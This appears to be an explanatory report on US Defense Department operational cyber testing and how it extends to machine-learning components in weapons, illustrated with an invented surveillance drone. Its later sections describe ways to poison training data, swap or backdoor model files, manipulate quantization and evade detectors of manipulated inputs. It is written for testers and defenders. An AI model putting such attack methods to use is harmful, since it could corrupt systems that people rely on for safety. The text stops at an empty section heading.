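# Cyber adversarial assessment in US operational testing and its extension to AI-enabled weapons

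## What the two test phases are and who requires them

Operational testing is the stage of US weapons procurement in which an ordinary military unit tries to do its job with a new system, in conditions as close to war as the testers can arrange. For decades the simulated enemy in these tests fired missiles, flew aircraft and jammed radios, and now it also breaks into computers. In *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014), J. Michael Gilmore, then the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), told the services' testers to include cyber threats "with the same rigor as other threats". The director's office, also called DOT&E, approves operational test plans for listed weapons programs and reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress.

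DOT&E expects cyber testing in two phases. The first is a cooperative search for weaknesses. In the second, a team portraying a real adversary attacks the system while trained users carry out a mission. Both phases date from 2014, when almost all the software being tested was code that programmers had written line by line. Some newer weapons also carry a trained machine-learning model, such as one that labels targets in camera images, and nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line. Whether the two phases can expose such a model's weaknesses depends a good deal on what the rules require testers to do, and those rules have changed several times.

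The Defense Department adopted "War Department" as a secondary title after a presidential executive order, as MeriTalk reported, so many of its rules from 2026 carry the name Department of War.

### Developmental tests, operational tests and the authority to operate

Developmental testing comes earlier and mainly serves the engineers. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), the manual for the cyber part of this testing, lists the purposes as measuring progress, identifying problems, characterising what the system can and cannot do, and managing technical risk. The testing follows a "test-fix-test" pattern, in which engineers find a vulnerability, fix it and test again.

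Operational testers assess whether a unit equipped with the system can carry out its mission. In 2014, DOT&E therefore defined "the system" broadly to include hardware, software, operators, maintainers, and their training and tactics. A weapon with sound software can still do badly in such a test if the crew cannot tell that a display is wrong or if nobody has practised restoring the system from a backup.

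The 2026 manual provides for adversarial tactics in developmental tests as well as operational ones. It also provides for events that combine adversarial and cooperative work, which testers call "purple team testing". Developmental and operational tests differ in the question they are meant to answer and in how realistic the setting is, and the manual states that cyber developmental testing does not replace operational testing. Under the 2014 procedures, however, a test agency could conduct the cooperative phase as part of developmental testing if the setting was operationally realistic and DOT&E had agreed in advance.

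An authority to operate is a designated official's decision to accept the risk of running a system, made through the Risk Management Framework, the Department's process for selecting and checking security controls. Gilmore's memo made operational cyber testing independent of that process, so a program that had completed the process still had to be tested. Under the 2026 manual, heads of the services and agencies must require cyber developmental testing before every authorisation decision, and program managers must give the results of survivability testing to the authorising officials. The 2014 checklist for test planners also covered whether the system would have its accreditation before operational testing began and, if not, why not. A system will therefore often have permission to operate before its operational test, but the test can still show that an attacker is able to stop the mission.

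### What DOT&E approves and what the test agencies do

DOT&E's authority comes from Title 10 of the United States Code, the body of federal law on the armed forces. DoD Manual 5000.99, *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), cites sections 139, 4171, 4172 and 4231 of that title. Section 139 establishes the director's post. Section 4171 bars a major program from going beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing, which may not start until the director has approved the test plan in writing. Section 4172 covers live fire testing, the testing of survivability and lethality. The Defense Acquisition University's reference page *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* still uses that section's former number, 2366.

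In practice the director's power is mostly a power to approve or withhold approval. DOT&E keeps an oversight list of programs. For each program on it, the office must approve the overall test strategy, usually a document called the Test and Evaluation Master Plan, and then the individual plans for operational and live fire tests. Manual 5000.99 obliges the testers to submit a final plan at least 30 calendar days before the test starts. DOT&E staff and deputy directors can approve tests of components and subsystems; the director approves tests of early configurations, of the complete system, and of the system joined to the others on which it depends. The director also decides on any request from a listed program to depart from the manual's procedures. (In a memorandum of 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a significant reduction of the office, according to Everstine, in *Hegseth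 Memo Targets Pentagon Test And Evaluation Office*.)

Operational test agencies conduct the tests. Gilmore addressed his 2014 memo to five of them: the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity, and the Joint Interoperability Test Command. An agency drafts the plan, runs the event, evaluates the result and writes the report. Manual 5000.99 requires the agency to use trained operators, including cyber defenders, and equipment representative of what the forces will receive. It must represent both the most likely and the most dangerous of the adversary's validated courses of action. The agency uses known and newly discovered vulnerabilities to try to degrade critical functions during the users' mission, and observes how users, maintainers and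 defenders respond until they have fully restored the system.

Agencies also have their own working procedures. OPTEVFOR, the Navy's agency, first published its *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* in May 2020 and released the fourth version on 24 October 2025.

### The cooperative assessment and the adversarial assessment

DOT&E currently defines the two phases in section 4.1 of its *Cyber Operational Test and Evaluation Guidebook*, version 1.0, dated 31 January 2025 and released on 14 February. The division goes back to Gilmore's 2014 procedures, which also give the reasons for it.

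The first phase is the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment (CVPA). In 2014, DOT&E defined its purposes as providing a comprehensive picture of the system's cyber condition in a fully operational context and, where necessary, substituting for the reconnaissance that an attacker would otherwise have to do. Testers work overtly. They read documents, inspect equipment, interview staff, run automated scans, try to crack passwords and use exploitation tools where they apply, preferably in the intended operational environment with representative operators and administrators present. For each technique, they record the starting point, whether it worked, how long it took and how difficult it was. "Low" difficulty means someone without formal training or material support could do it, while "high" means it would take state-of-the-art training and ample support, such as a nation state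 can supply.

The second phase is the adversarial assessment, or AA. It tests whether a unit equipped with the system can support its missions while withstanding the kind of cyber activity that intelligence agencies have validated as the threat. The attackers are a red team, an authorised group that portrays the adversary. The 2014 procedures called for a red team certified by the National Security Agency, and Manual 5000.99 makes that certification mandatory for tests on the Department's information networks. The red team tries to cause mission effects, meaning an actual loss of the unit's ability to do its tasks. The testers measure how long the defenders take to detect and contain each intrusion, and how long the unit takes to recover the capability it lost. DOT&E (2018) added that the defenders' tools and roles in the test should match those planned for the deployed system. Testing with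 a stronger or weaker defence than the fleet will have would invalidate the result.

A commander cannot tell from even a long list of vulnerabilities found in the cooperative phase whether the mission would fail, because some vulnerabilities give an attacker no way to affect the mission and alert defenders may close others in time. The adversarial phase can test this, but only if the red team gets far enough to threaten the mission.

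The first phase serves as reconnaissance for the second because a red team has only the time that the test schedule allows, whereas a patient adversary may study a weapon's networks for months before acting. The 2014 procedures let the team use as much of the cooperative phase's data as it needs if it lacks the opportunity to do its own reconnaissance, or if the testers want to be sure of covering every critical vulnerability. A red team that starts with this data can show what a well-informed attacker would do to the mission, but it reveals much less about how hard it would be for an attacker to become well informed. The red team will also probably not test any part of the system that the cooperative team never examined, which matters a good deal for a component that the usual scanning tools cannot examine.

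### How the requirement developed

Operational testing of computer security predates the two phases. A footnote in the 2014 procedures lists three earlier DOT&E memos, dated 21 January 2009, 4 November 2010 and 1 February 2013. All three titles use the field's older name, "information assurance", and the 2010 memo clarifies the 2009 procedures. Under this earlier guidance, testers followed a "six-step" process.

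Gilmore replaced it on 1 August 2014. His memo covered every program on the oversight list that could send or receive digital information, even if only through a USB stick. A system with a two-way connection to an outside network, direct or indirect, had to go through both phases. For other systems, the test agency proposed a level of testing and DOT&E decided case by case. If a program delivered frequent software upgrades, the agency had to assess the risk at each delivery and propose how much new testing it warranted. Gilmore also said DOT&E would judge a cyber test's adequacy by whether the agency had followed these procedures.

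On 3 April 2018 DOT&E issued another memo under the same title, presumably to replace the 2014 one, and that May it published the guidance on defenders mentioned above. The 2018 memo remained in effect for more than six years.

The Department replaced the whole structure on 9 December 2024, when Douglas C. Schmidt, the director at the time, approved a new parent instruction, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), numbered 5000.98. Five manuals accompanied it, including 5000.99 on survivability and lethality and 5000.101 on AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The first page of Manual 5000.99 cancels the April 2018 memo and three others, and states that the manual incorporates their content. A February 2025 notice to the Department of the Air Force's *Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2025) states that the new instruction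 replaced all Defense Department policy on operational and live fire testing.

Manual 5000.99 changed more than the numbering. It groups cyber attack with blast, jamming, directed energy and chemical agents as threats that a weapon must survive, and it keeps the two-phase idea by setting out cooperative and adversarial tests for the whole group. The manual describes cooperative testing as trying to defeat a system's security features under conditions that the system's owner and the testers define together. In adversarial testing, an emulated enemy acts against a unit that is carrying out its mission. According to the manual's table of activities, programs repeat cooperative testing for each acquisition decision, but whether they repeat adversarial testing depends on their "pathway", or procurement route (urgent, software, major capability and so on).

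In December 2024, cyber testers lost the procedure written solely for cyber testing, and a guidebook filled that gap in early 2025. Unlike a manual, the guidebook is advisory, but the difference is smaller than it looks because a test agency that ignores it still needs the office that wrote the guidebook to approve its test plan.

### What is in force now

DOT&E meant the guidebook to lapse when joint guidance for developmental and operational cyber testing appeared. The cyber developmental test manual that took effect on 25 February 2026, numbered 5000.103, is probably not that guidance, because the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering issued it, and it prescribes developmental testing and leaves the operational requirement standing. If so, the condition for the guidebook's expiry remains unmet. This is an inference from the manual's scope, not a DOT&E announcement.

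The binding December 2024 rules were still in force without amendment in mid-July 2026. The Department of War's official register, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, listed all five December 2024 manuals that month and recorded no change to any of them. DOT&E's page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* listed the same set. In an instruction of 15 July 2026 on testing certain cyber capabilities, the Department of War (2026) directed providers to follow Instruction 5000.98 and Manual 5000.99.

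These requirements may soon change. In its annual report for fiscal year 2025, DOT&E promised to overhaul test policy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, was also pressing for revisions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) made 13 recommendations, and as of March 2026 the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering planned to work with DOT&E on revised test policies by the end of that year. The Army expected to finish its own revisions a year later. But GAO's criticisms are that testers join programs too late, testing is not iterative enough, and programs make too little use of digital replicas of their systems. Revised policies could address all of these without changing the two cyber phases.

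### How a trained model differs from ordinary code

Ordinary software follows rules that programmers write. If a launcher must refuse any firing command without a valid key, one programmer writes that rule, and another can read it, test it and find the faulty line if it is wrong. Nobody writes an equivalent rule for a model that recognises tanks. Developers collect thousands of labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its outputs match the labels often enough. Those parameters determine what the finished model labels as a tank. Ordinary code loads the image, runs the arithmetic and passes on the label, but an engineer could understand every line of it and still not know how the model will label the next picture. Because the model's behaviour comes from its training data, retraining it on different data can change what the weapon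 does even if the surrounding code stays the same.

A model can fail even when its software has no flaw. Suppose that nearly all the tanks in the training images stand on sand. The model may have learned to recognise the sand as much as the tanks, and may miss a tank in a snowy forest. The code has run correctly and no one has broken in, so there is nothing to patch. The remedy is to retrain the model on better data. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists among the challenges for testers that black-box software or AI components "lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios". Conventional programs also have untested cases, but a tester can read their code for hints of where they might fail. The minimum data that DOT&E prescribed for the cooperative phase in 2014 consisted of software vulnerabilities with severity codes, intrusion techniques, cracked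 passwords and a baseline of controls on accounts, updates and network boundaries. A team could collect all of this, find no problems, and still not know that the model may miss a tank in snow. An adversary could exploit that weakness without touching the network.

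## Ranking cyber risks by their effect on the mission

*DoD Joint Cyber T&E Policy and Guidance* (Standard and Thomas, 2023), a briefing by officials from the developmental-test office and DOT&E, called exhaustive testing impossible and told programs to "scope to what matters". Testers decide what matters using a mission-based cyber risk assessment, which ranks possible cyber attacks by their effect on the mission. Defense Department policy requires this assessment, and the 2026 manual on cyber developmental testing sets its minimum content. Programs repeat the assessment as the design, mission or threat changes, so a weapon may have been through several by the time operational testing starts.

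### An invented aircraft

The example used here to illustrate the procedure is an uncrewed aircraft that searches for mobile missile launchers. The aircraft and all its scores below are hypothetical. The same example also illustrates later stages of the testing.

A camera on the aircraft feeds an on-board machine-learning model, which flags anything that looks like a missile launcher. An operator in a ground station reviews the imagery and confirms which objects are targets. Before a flight, the maintenance crew connects a loader, a portable device that carries software and model files to the aircraft. The imagery from each flight goes back to a depot, which uses it to retrain the model once a month. The new model file reaches the aircraft through the loader, so imagery from one month's flights affects what the model recognises the next month.

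### From the mission to a list of attacks

The analysts first name the mission, which here is to find launchers in an assigned area and report the confirmed ones before they move. They then list the functions and data the mission depends on. These include navigation, the camera, the flags, the link to the ground station and the operator's confirmation, as well as the model file and the imagery stored at the depot, which are easier to forget. The Department calls this step criticality analysis. Analysts break the mission into critical tasks, then break the system into the physical parts (such as a controller) and logical parts (such as a database) that support those tasks.

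Next, the analysts trace how an adversary could reach each of these functions. The attacker usually gets in somewhere, moves from one machine to another, keeps control of any planted code and finally causes an effect. To trace these steps, the analysts need at least the latest design details, a current description of the threat and a list of known vulnerabilities, according to Standard and Thomas.

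For each path, the analysts then estimate how likely the attack is to succeed and how much it would harm the mission. Operators, maintainers, defenders and engineers have to help estimate the harm, because a penetration tester may know how to steal a password but not how long a surveillance crew can manage without video. Finally, the analysts choose the attack scenarios worth testing and recommend fixes.

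Several methods follow this outline. Standard (2021) names the cyber table top and the Mission Risk Assessment Process for Cyber. The Air Force developed the latter, which AFOTEC's *USAF Mission-Based Risk Assessment Process for Cyber* describes as suitable for business systems as well as programs. *Mission Based Risk Assessment (MBRA)*, by Brunton and Saunders, presents a broader DOT&E approach, FRAMERS, which covers the full spectrum of threats to a weapon's survivability. Distribution of some of the services' own methods is restricted, but the Department publishes a long guide to the table top.

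### The cyber table top

The cyber table top dates from 2014, according to a webinar abstract on BrightTALK. Scanning tools were producing so many findings that Defense Department customers could not tell which ones might lead to mission failure. The table top brings together people who understand the attacks and people who understand the mission. The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) compares it to a wargame, but the exercise has no moves and countermoves, and nobody attacks a live system.

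Three teams take part. A control team runs the exercise and keeps the records. An operational team plans the mission. It consists of the weapon's users, maintainers and cyber defenders, and engineers who know the design. A cyber opposing force devises the attacks. It usually has four to eight members, with backgrounds in penetration testing, red teams or offensive cyber operations. One person can serve on more than one team.

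Preparation takes 30 to 60 days. The control team decides which subsystems are in scope, the operational team writes a mission with a timeline, and the opposing force studies the design documents. The guide's worked example also uses an uncrewed aircraft. A unit must watch a terrorist camp called Mordor for 24 hours, flying in six-hour rotations from a base called the Shire. The opposing force must stop the unit from getting useful video of a visiting leader.

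The exercise takes three to five days, with up to 20 minutes for each attack. A member of the opposing force describes the attack, the system it targets and when in the mission it would happen. The operational team then explains how the crew would respond, what workarounds it has and how long recovery would take. These answers often change the attack. For instance, if the crew has a spare data link, the attackers may look for a way to disable both links. An attack has to look feasible from the documents, but nobody needs to have demonstrated it.

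Analysis takes another 30 to 60 days, mostly in three working meetings of up to three days each. The analysts fill in a table with one row per attack. The leader of the opposing force has to justify each likelihood in writing, and a word like "easy" is not enough. Ways of getting in go on a separate sheet from effects, because entry alone does not harm the mission. The analysts then recommend one of four actions for each attack: test it, accept the risk, mitigate it or analyse it further. In the Mordor example, they would test whether malware from a maintenance laptop could alter imagery stored on the aircraft. They would accept the risk that fake websites might trick operators into revealing their passwords.

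The last step, which has no fixed duration, is a report to the program's leaders. The Department of War suggests holding the exercise at the Secret level even when the design documents are unclassified, so most of the findings are presumably not public, although the method is.

### Scoring three attacks on the aircraft

The guide's sample scheme scores likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5. Likelihood combines the cost of an attack with its chance of success. Consequence has separate columns for delay to the mission, loss of system performance and loss of data. A delay of less than five minutes scores 1, one of 30 minutes to an hour scores 3, and one of more than two and a half hours scores 5. Programs write their own criteria, and the Department advises them to finish the criteria early. The longer a team waits, the greater the risk that it will adjust the numbers to suit the result it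 expected.

A team assessing the invented aircraft might score three attack paths like this:

| Attack path | Effect on the mission | Likelihood | Consequence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen ground-station credentials | The attacker logs in and cuts the video until the crew restores it | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Replaced model file | The aircraft flies with a model that ignores launchers | 2 | 5 | 10 |
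| Poisoned returned imagery | The next monthly model misses launchers of one type | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The last column multiplies the probability of a cyber event by its consequence, a common definition of cyber risk to a system that Garstka gave in a conference briefing. Stolen credentials have the highest product, so the red team would start there.

Suppose the team raises the likelihood of a replaced model file from 2 to 3. The product becomes 15, and the top two attacks change places. A planning assumption could justify this change, and so determine which attack is tested first, without any new evidence about the aircraft. When threat intelligence is short, the Department lets the opposing force assume a highly capable adversary with access to the supply chain. Such an adversary could tamper with the loader before delivery, so a 3 seems at least as reasonable as a 2.

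Multiplying scores from 1 to 5 is also a problem because the scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank things without fixing the distances between them. A probability times a measured loss, by contrast, gives an expected loss that can be compared with others. On the sample scale for delay, a score of 3 means less than 60 minutes and a 5 means more than 150, so the real losses differ by a factor of more than 2.5 while the scores differ by a factor of about 1.7.

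That gap is large enough to reverse the ranking even if the scores stay the same. Suppose that the first two consequence scores both came from delays, and that stealing credentials is twice as likely to succeed as replacing the file, as the scores of 4 and 2 suggest. If the file attack succeeds with probability *p*, its expected delay is more than 150*p* minutes. The expected delay from stolen credentials is less than 2*p* × 60, or 120*p* minutes, so the file attack is the greater risk. But the likelihood scale may be just as uneven. If stealing credentials is ten times as likely to succeed, a 45-minute delay from that attack outweighs any delay from the file attack shorter than seven and a half hours. The scores alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

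The Department of War's guide has analysts plot each attack on a five-by-five grid, with consequence along the bottom and likelihood up the side, instead of multiplying the two scores. This is a better way to present the aircraft's risks because it keeps rare, severe attacks visibly separate from common, minor ones. The difficulty remains, though, because whoever colours the cells still has to decide whether a 2 and a 5 are worse than a 4 and a 3.

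### Adversary intent and silent failures

The guide also uses "likelihood" more narrowly than ordinary speech does. The number describes whether an attack would work and how much effort it would take, not the adversary's intent or the probability of an attack. Even with perfect scales, then, the product would give the loss to expect if the adversary attempted the attack.

The Department of War leaves intent out because intelligence analysts often cannot supply threat information that applies to a particular system, and general briefings do not cover an adversary's future capabilities. The exercise therefore concentrates on what an adversary could attack. That seems sensible for a weapon that will serve for decades, since intentions can change much faster than designs. But elsewhere in the same guide, the Department tells testers to concentrate on actions for which a threat has both the capability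 and the intent. Whoever chooses the tests therefore has to consider intent without help from the likelihood score.

Sparse data affects the three paths unequally. Penetration testers routinely steal passwords, so the 4 for credentials is based on experience. The 2 for poisoned imagery may mean that the attack is hard or only that none of the scorers has tried it, and a reader can't tell which from the number.

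The sample criteria can also underrate attacks that leave everything apparently working. After the depot has trained the model on poisoned imagery, the aircraft takes off on time, its software runs normally and no data leaks. Someone applying the criteria literally could score the consequence as 1, while the table above gives it a 4. The score depends on how the team worded its list of functions, and either of two wordings would look natural in a design document. If the list includes "find launchers", with a required success rate, a model that misses launchers has lost part of a critical function. If the entry is "process imagery and display flags", the function is intact.

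The analysis table makes this worse because it records the effects that operators would expect to observe, and a missed launcher gives them nothing to observe. The operator's review should catch many false flags, but it will catch missed launchers only if someone watches the unflagged footage closely. Participants in a table top can ask whether anyone would do that, but they need a test with real operators to find out.

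A team may leave poisoning off the list. The Mordor mission lasts about 25 hours, but poisoned imagery does its damage after the next monthly retraining. The depot may also lie outside the system's authorisation boundary, and the Department warns that exploring interfaces beyond that boundary may not be feasible. A team could therefore follow the guide faithfully, leave the depot out of scope and never score the third path.

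None of this is inherent in the method. The guide allows for scenarios that last months, and teams can add a column for wrong outputs, but someone would have to think to ask for these things. The suggested rosters include specialists in radar, satellite communications and cryptography, but no machine-learning engineers. This is a little surprising, because Standard and Thomas had already listed machine learning among the evolving parts of the attack surface in 2023.

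### Revising the ranking after tests

Defenders of the method can reply that the ranking is meant to help testers decide where to look first, not to serve as a measurement, and that the test results then correct it. The guide supports this reading. It says that the attack list is not exhaustive and that testing is the most effective way to resolve uncertainty in the findings. After a test, a program can hold a one-day "mini" table top to reassess the risks.

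For the replaced model file, testers could put an altered file on the loader in a laboratory and see whether the aircraft accepts it. If the aircraft rejects every such file, the likelihood might fall to 1 and the product to 5, but if it accepts the first one, they might rise to 4 and 20. Either result would make the argument over 10 and 12 irrelevant, and the trial would probably cost far less than a flight test.

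This defence is good for attacks near the top of the list but much weaker for those near the bottom, because an attack that nobody tests produces no result to correct its score. Poisoned imagery comes last of the three here, and on a list of 50 attacks it might well rank too low to be tested. A low score can also reduce the amount of testing, as well as delay it. OPTEVFOR states that table tops are not operational test events and must not replace testing, but accepts that they can reduce the scope of operational testing.

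Testers can guard against this by choosing some attacks to test because the consequences would be severe or because little is known about their likelihood. The guide allows both, since high mission impact is one reason to prioritize a finding and a team can recommend a test simply to find out how large a risk is. By that standard, all three attacks on the aircraft deserve some kind of test, and poisoned imagery deserves one largely because its likelihood is a guess.

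Monthly retraining also raises the question of when to revise the ranking. Standard and Thomas called for a new or updated assessment when requirements, design, mission, functions, interfaces or threats change, but it is unclear whether a retrained model counts as such a change. OPTEVFOR asks three questions about a system that has already had a cyber test: whether the program has made changes to correct the deficiencies found, whether any changes have opened new attack paths, and whether new threats have appeared. If all the answers are no, another test may be unnecessary. April's model arrives through the same loader and in the same kind of file as March's, so a tester could honestly answer no to all three questions even though the aircraft may no longer recognise a launcher that it flagged in March.

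## Listing the ways to attack a machine-learning component

To judge whether a change has opened a new attack path, testers need a list of the existing paths, and adding a machine-learning model makes that list longer. Paragraph 3.4.b of *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to "consider the expanded attack surface with respect to the data, model, and sensing capabilities". An attack surface is all the points at which an adversary could influence a system. For the uncrewed aircraft in the example, these points range from the photographs used to train the model to the ground under the camera.

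Paragraph 3.4.a is stricter and requires survivability testing to include data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, extraction and "counter-AI techniques", which the manual's glossary does not define. The manual mainly concerns models that learn from labelled examples, as the aircraft's model does, and it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It does not list entry points, so each program has to identify its own.

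### Evasion, poisoning, interrogation and extraction

Evasion means altering what a model sees in use so that it gives a wrong output. For example, a patterned panel could stop the aircraft's model from flagging a launcher. Data poisoning means tampering with the data that developers use to train, validate or test a model. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists difficulties for testers, including models' sensitivity to small changes in input, which evasion exploits, and their dependence on training data, which poisoning exploits.

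The standard reference for the research vocabulary is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines poisoning as an attack on the training stage. The Pentagon's definition also covers test data, which is useful for testers because someone who corrupts the test images can make a bad model look good without harming the model itself.

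The manual defines interrogation as querying an AI system to obtain information or responses. Read literally, that includes an operator's normal use of the aircraft. Vassilev and colleagues instead treat "query access" as a capability on which several attacks depend. An attacker who can submit images and see the model's answers can search for an image that fools it, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An enemy on the ground could hardly make that many queries of a passing aircraft, although watching whether it circles back over a vehicle might reveal a little. Someone with a copy of the model file could run the queries quickly and unobserved.

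The manual oddly defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which describes an analyst's use of AI rather than an attack on it. Researchers use the word for an attack. In NIST's taxonomy, model extraction means learning a model's architecture or parameters, usually by querying it, while data reconstruction means recovering its training data. (In that taxonomy, "training data extraction" applies only to generative models.) With a copy of the aircraft's model, an adversary could rehearse evasion in private. Recovered training images might show which launchers US forces had photographed, and from where.

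An attacker without a perfect copy of a model can train a substitute and design an evasion attack against it, and such attacks often work on the real model too. The results that Vassilev and colleagues review suggest that exact extraction is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally hard to obtain in general. But an adversary who recovers a crashed aircraft may be able to read the model file directly if the designers have not encrypted it.

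DOT&E presumably meant extraction in the research sense, since paragraph 3.4.a lists it among attacks. But under the glossary's wording, a test agency could claim to have covered extraction without trying to copy the model or recover training data. Planners can avoid this by stating in the test plan which of the two the team will attempt.

The list also has no specific term for replacing the aircraft's model file, which scored 10 in the earlier ranking. This is not data poisoning, because the attacker never touches the data. NIST calls it model poisoning, meaning direct interference with the model or its parameters. The manual's broad definition of evasion might cover it, as might "counter-AI techniques", but a team working only from the four defined terms could easily leave it out. It is safer to list the places where an attacker could get in and then identify the attacks each one allows.

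### The entry points in life-cycle order

The table lists ways to attack the invented aircraft's machine-learning component. Its entries are inferences from the aircraft's design and published research, not requirements. An "ordinary scan" here means an automated check of software and settings for known weaknesses. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file will almost certainly change the hash.

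| Entry point | Access an attacker needs | What could change | What an ordinary scan would show | What could reveal tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected images and labels | A labeller's account, write access to storage, or a chance to stage the scene | Images, labels or both | Weak passwords and unpatched servers | Records of origin; a second team's labels for a random sample |
| Pretrained weights from outside | Control of the supplier's release or of the download | Parameters, including a hidden response to a trigger | Possibly malicious code in the file, but nothing about the parameters | A failed signature check, if the swap happened in transit; otherwise only the model's behaviour |
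| Training code and computers | A developer's account or control of a software library | Code, settings or the random numbers used in training | Known flaws in libraries and operating systems | Code review, change history, a controlled retraining |
| Model store | Write permission | Which model goes to the aircraft | Excessive permissions and missing updates | A hash that differs from the approved one |
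| Conversion for the aircraft's hardware | Control of the conversion tool or its computer | The behaviour of the converted model | Known flaws in the tool | Different answers from the original and converted models |
| Loader | Possession of the device, or access through its supplier or a maintenance network | The model file or other software | Known flaws, if the scanner supports the device | A failed signature check on the aircraft; the hash of the installed file |
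| Sensor | A presence in the scene, or access to the camera's settings | The scene or the picture | Nothing about the scene | Saved imagery, if someone examines it; a second sensor |
| Software that runs the model | Access to the on-board computer or to a software supplier | Image preparation, or the confidence needed for a flag | Known flaws, but probably not a wrong threshold | Unapproved settings; wrong answers on stored images |
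| Operator's display | Access to the ground station or the data link | The flags that the operator sees | The usual network and software flaws | A mismatch between the aircraft's log and the display |
| Imagery returned for retraining | Access to the depot or the transfer, or a chance to stage the scene | Next month's model | Flaws in the depot's computers, if they are in scope | Hashes taken from landing onwards; the new model's score on withheld images |

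A scan would find something useful in nearly every row, but mostly about how an attacker could get in and very little about what the attacker had done to the model. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), by staff of the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations that work with it, gives a hypothetical example of how this could mislead a program. Penetration testers look for familiar application flaws but never examine whether slightly altered inputs can make the model err, while a safety board approves the mechanical parts. Each group finds its own area acceptable, and nobody notices the model's weakness.

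NIST deliberately leaves conventional attacks on the surrounding computers to other publications, so a planner who uses only its taxonomy might overlook attacks on the operator's display. An attacker who deletes flags from that display can hide a launcher that the model correctly detected.

### Tampering before the model reaches the aircraft

Hashes are good evidence of whether a stored file has changed, but only since someone computed the hash. If an adversary parked decoys where the collecting aircraft would photograph them, the images were misleading before anyone could record a hash. Similarly, a valid signature on pretrained weights shows who released the file, but the supplier may have signed a model that was already corrupt.

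Vassilev and colleagues warn that users may be unable to find such corruption by auditing the weights. They also describe "latent" backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger and survive when developers retrain the last few layers on clean data. Some researchers have trained a second model to detect corrupted ones, but this requires training thousands of example models. A program office could probably do this for very few components.

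Developers will usually notice poisoning that degrades the whole model, because its accuracy scores drop. Poisoning that targets one type of launcher can do serious damage while barely changing the overall score. Suppose the test images contain 1,000 launchers, 20 of them of a new type, and a clean model finds 900, including 18 of the new type. A poisoned model that misses all 20 but is otherwise unchanged finds 882. Its overall detection rate falls from 90% to 88.2%, which the depot might mistake for normal month-to-month variation, while its rate for the new type falls from 90% to zero. Testers therefore need separate scores for each important type of target, with enough examples of each to make the scores meaningful.

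The manual offers some help by calling for an independent test dataset that shares no images with the developers' datasets and that testers keep from the developers. If testers run every monthly model on the same images, a sudden drop in performance on one type of launcher should stand out, provided the images include that type. The dataset also needs protection, because an attacker who had seen the images could try to poison the model without affecting its score on them.

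Testers cannot reliably check the training computers by retraining the model from the same data and comparing hashes, because training usually involves random choices. The Department of Defense's AI manual warns that several runs on the same inputs may produce different models, so the hashes could differ even without tampering. Testers would have to compare how the models behave, or ask the developers to record the random starting values and reproduce the whole setup. Attackers can also manipulate the random choices so that the model does worse on selected classes, an attack included in NIST's taxonomy. Testers could not count on a scanner to flag this, since it need not involve a known software flaw.

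Conversion breaks the chain of hashes. The aircraft's computer may be too small to run the original model, so engineers quantize it, storing its parameters at lower precision, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. Even a legitimate conversion changes the file's hash, so the approved hash of the original cannot show whether anyone tampered with the conversion. A conversion that nobody has tampered with can still make a model easier to fool, because rounding errors can grow as they pass through it. Vassilev and colleagues also cite research on language models in which the full-precision version appeared harmless but the quantized version behaved harmfully. The same attack may or may not work on an image detector. Testers should examine the converted model, because that is the one the aircraft runs, and record a new hash for it.

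All of these checks depend on access to the developer's work. The Department of Defense requires program managers to ensure that testers can obtain the training data, its metadata and the model's technical specifications. Under the manual, testers also work with the program manager on contract terms for access to trained parameters and the developer's computing environment. If the contract leaves out this access, testers may be able to examine the loader and the aircraft but almost nothing earlier in the table.

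### Tampering during and after a flight

The sensor is the only entry point on the aircraft that an attacker can use without touching a computer. Changing how a launcher looks from above involves no stolen password or strange network traffic for defenders to find. Any evidence is in the unflagged footage, which operators may not be watching.

If a developer offers a detector that warns of manipulated images, testers have good reason to be sceptical of it until people who know how it works have tried to defeat it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers bypassed ten methods of detecting manipulated inputs in one study and circumvented 13 defences in another. Theoretical work also suggests that detecting such inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. Adversarial training, in which developers add manipulated images with correct labels to the training set, has held up better,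 but it is expensive and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. A program that adopts it may miss a few more launchers every day, even if no adversary ever tries to manipulate an image.

The software that runs the model is easier to check. It applies a threshold, the minimum confidence at which a flag appears, and a change to that threshold could suppress flags even though the model file still has the correct hash. To find such a change, testers can compare the settings with the approved ones and run stored images through the complete aircraft system instead of through the model alone. They should also time the runs, because NIST's taxonomy includes "energy-latency" attacks, which use inputs that make a model consume more power or respond more slowly, and a small aircraft has little power or time to spare.

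The returned imagery restarts the life cycle, but the adversary can now influence what some of the pictures show, because the aircraft photographs the adversary's vehicles. The depot can use hashes to protect the files after landing, but not to detect a staged scene. If a later model fails, a technique called poison forensics can trace the failure to the training images that caused it, but only if the depot still has those images and knows which monthly model used them. The manual's requirement to document changes through data and model versioning would help the depot keep that record.

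### Experiments on evasion

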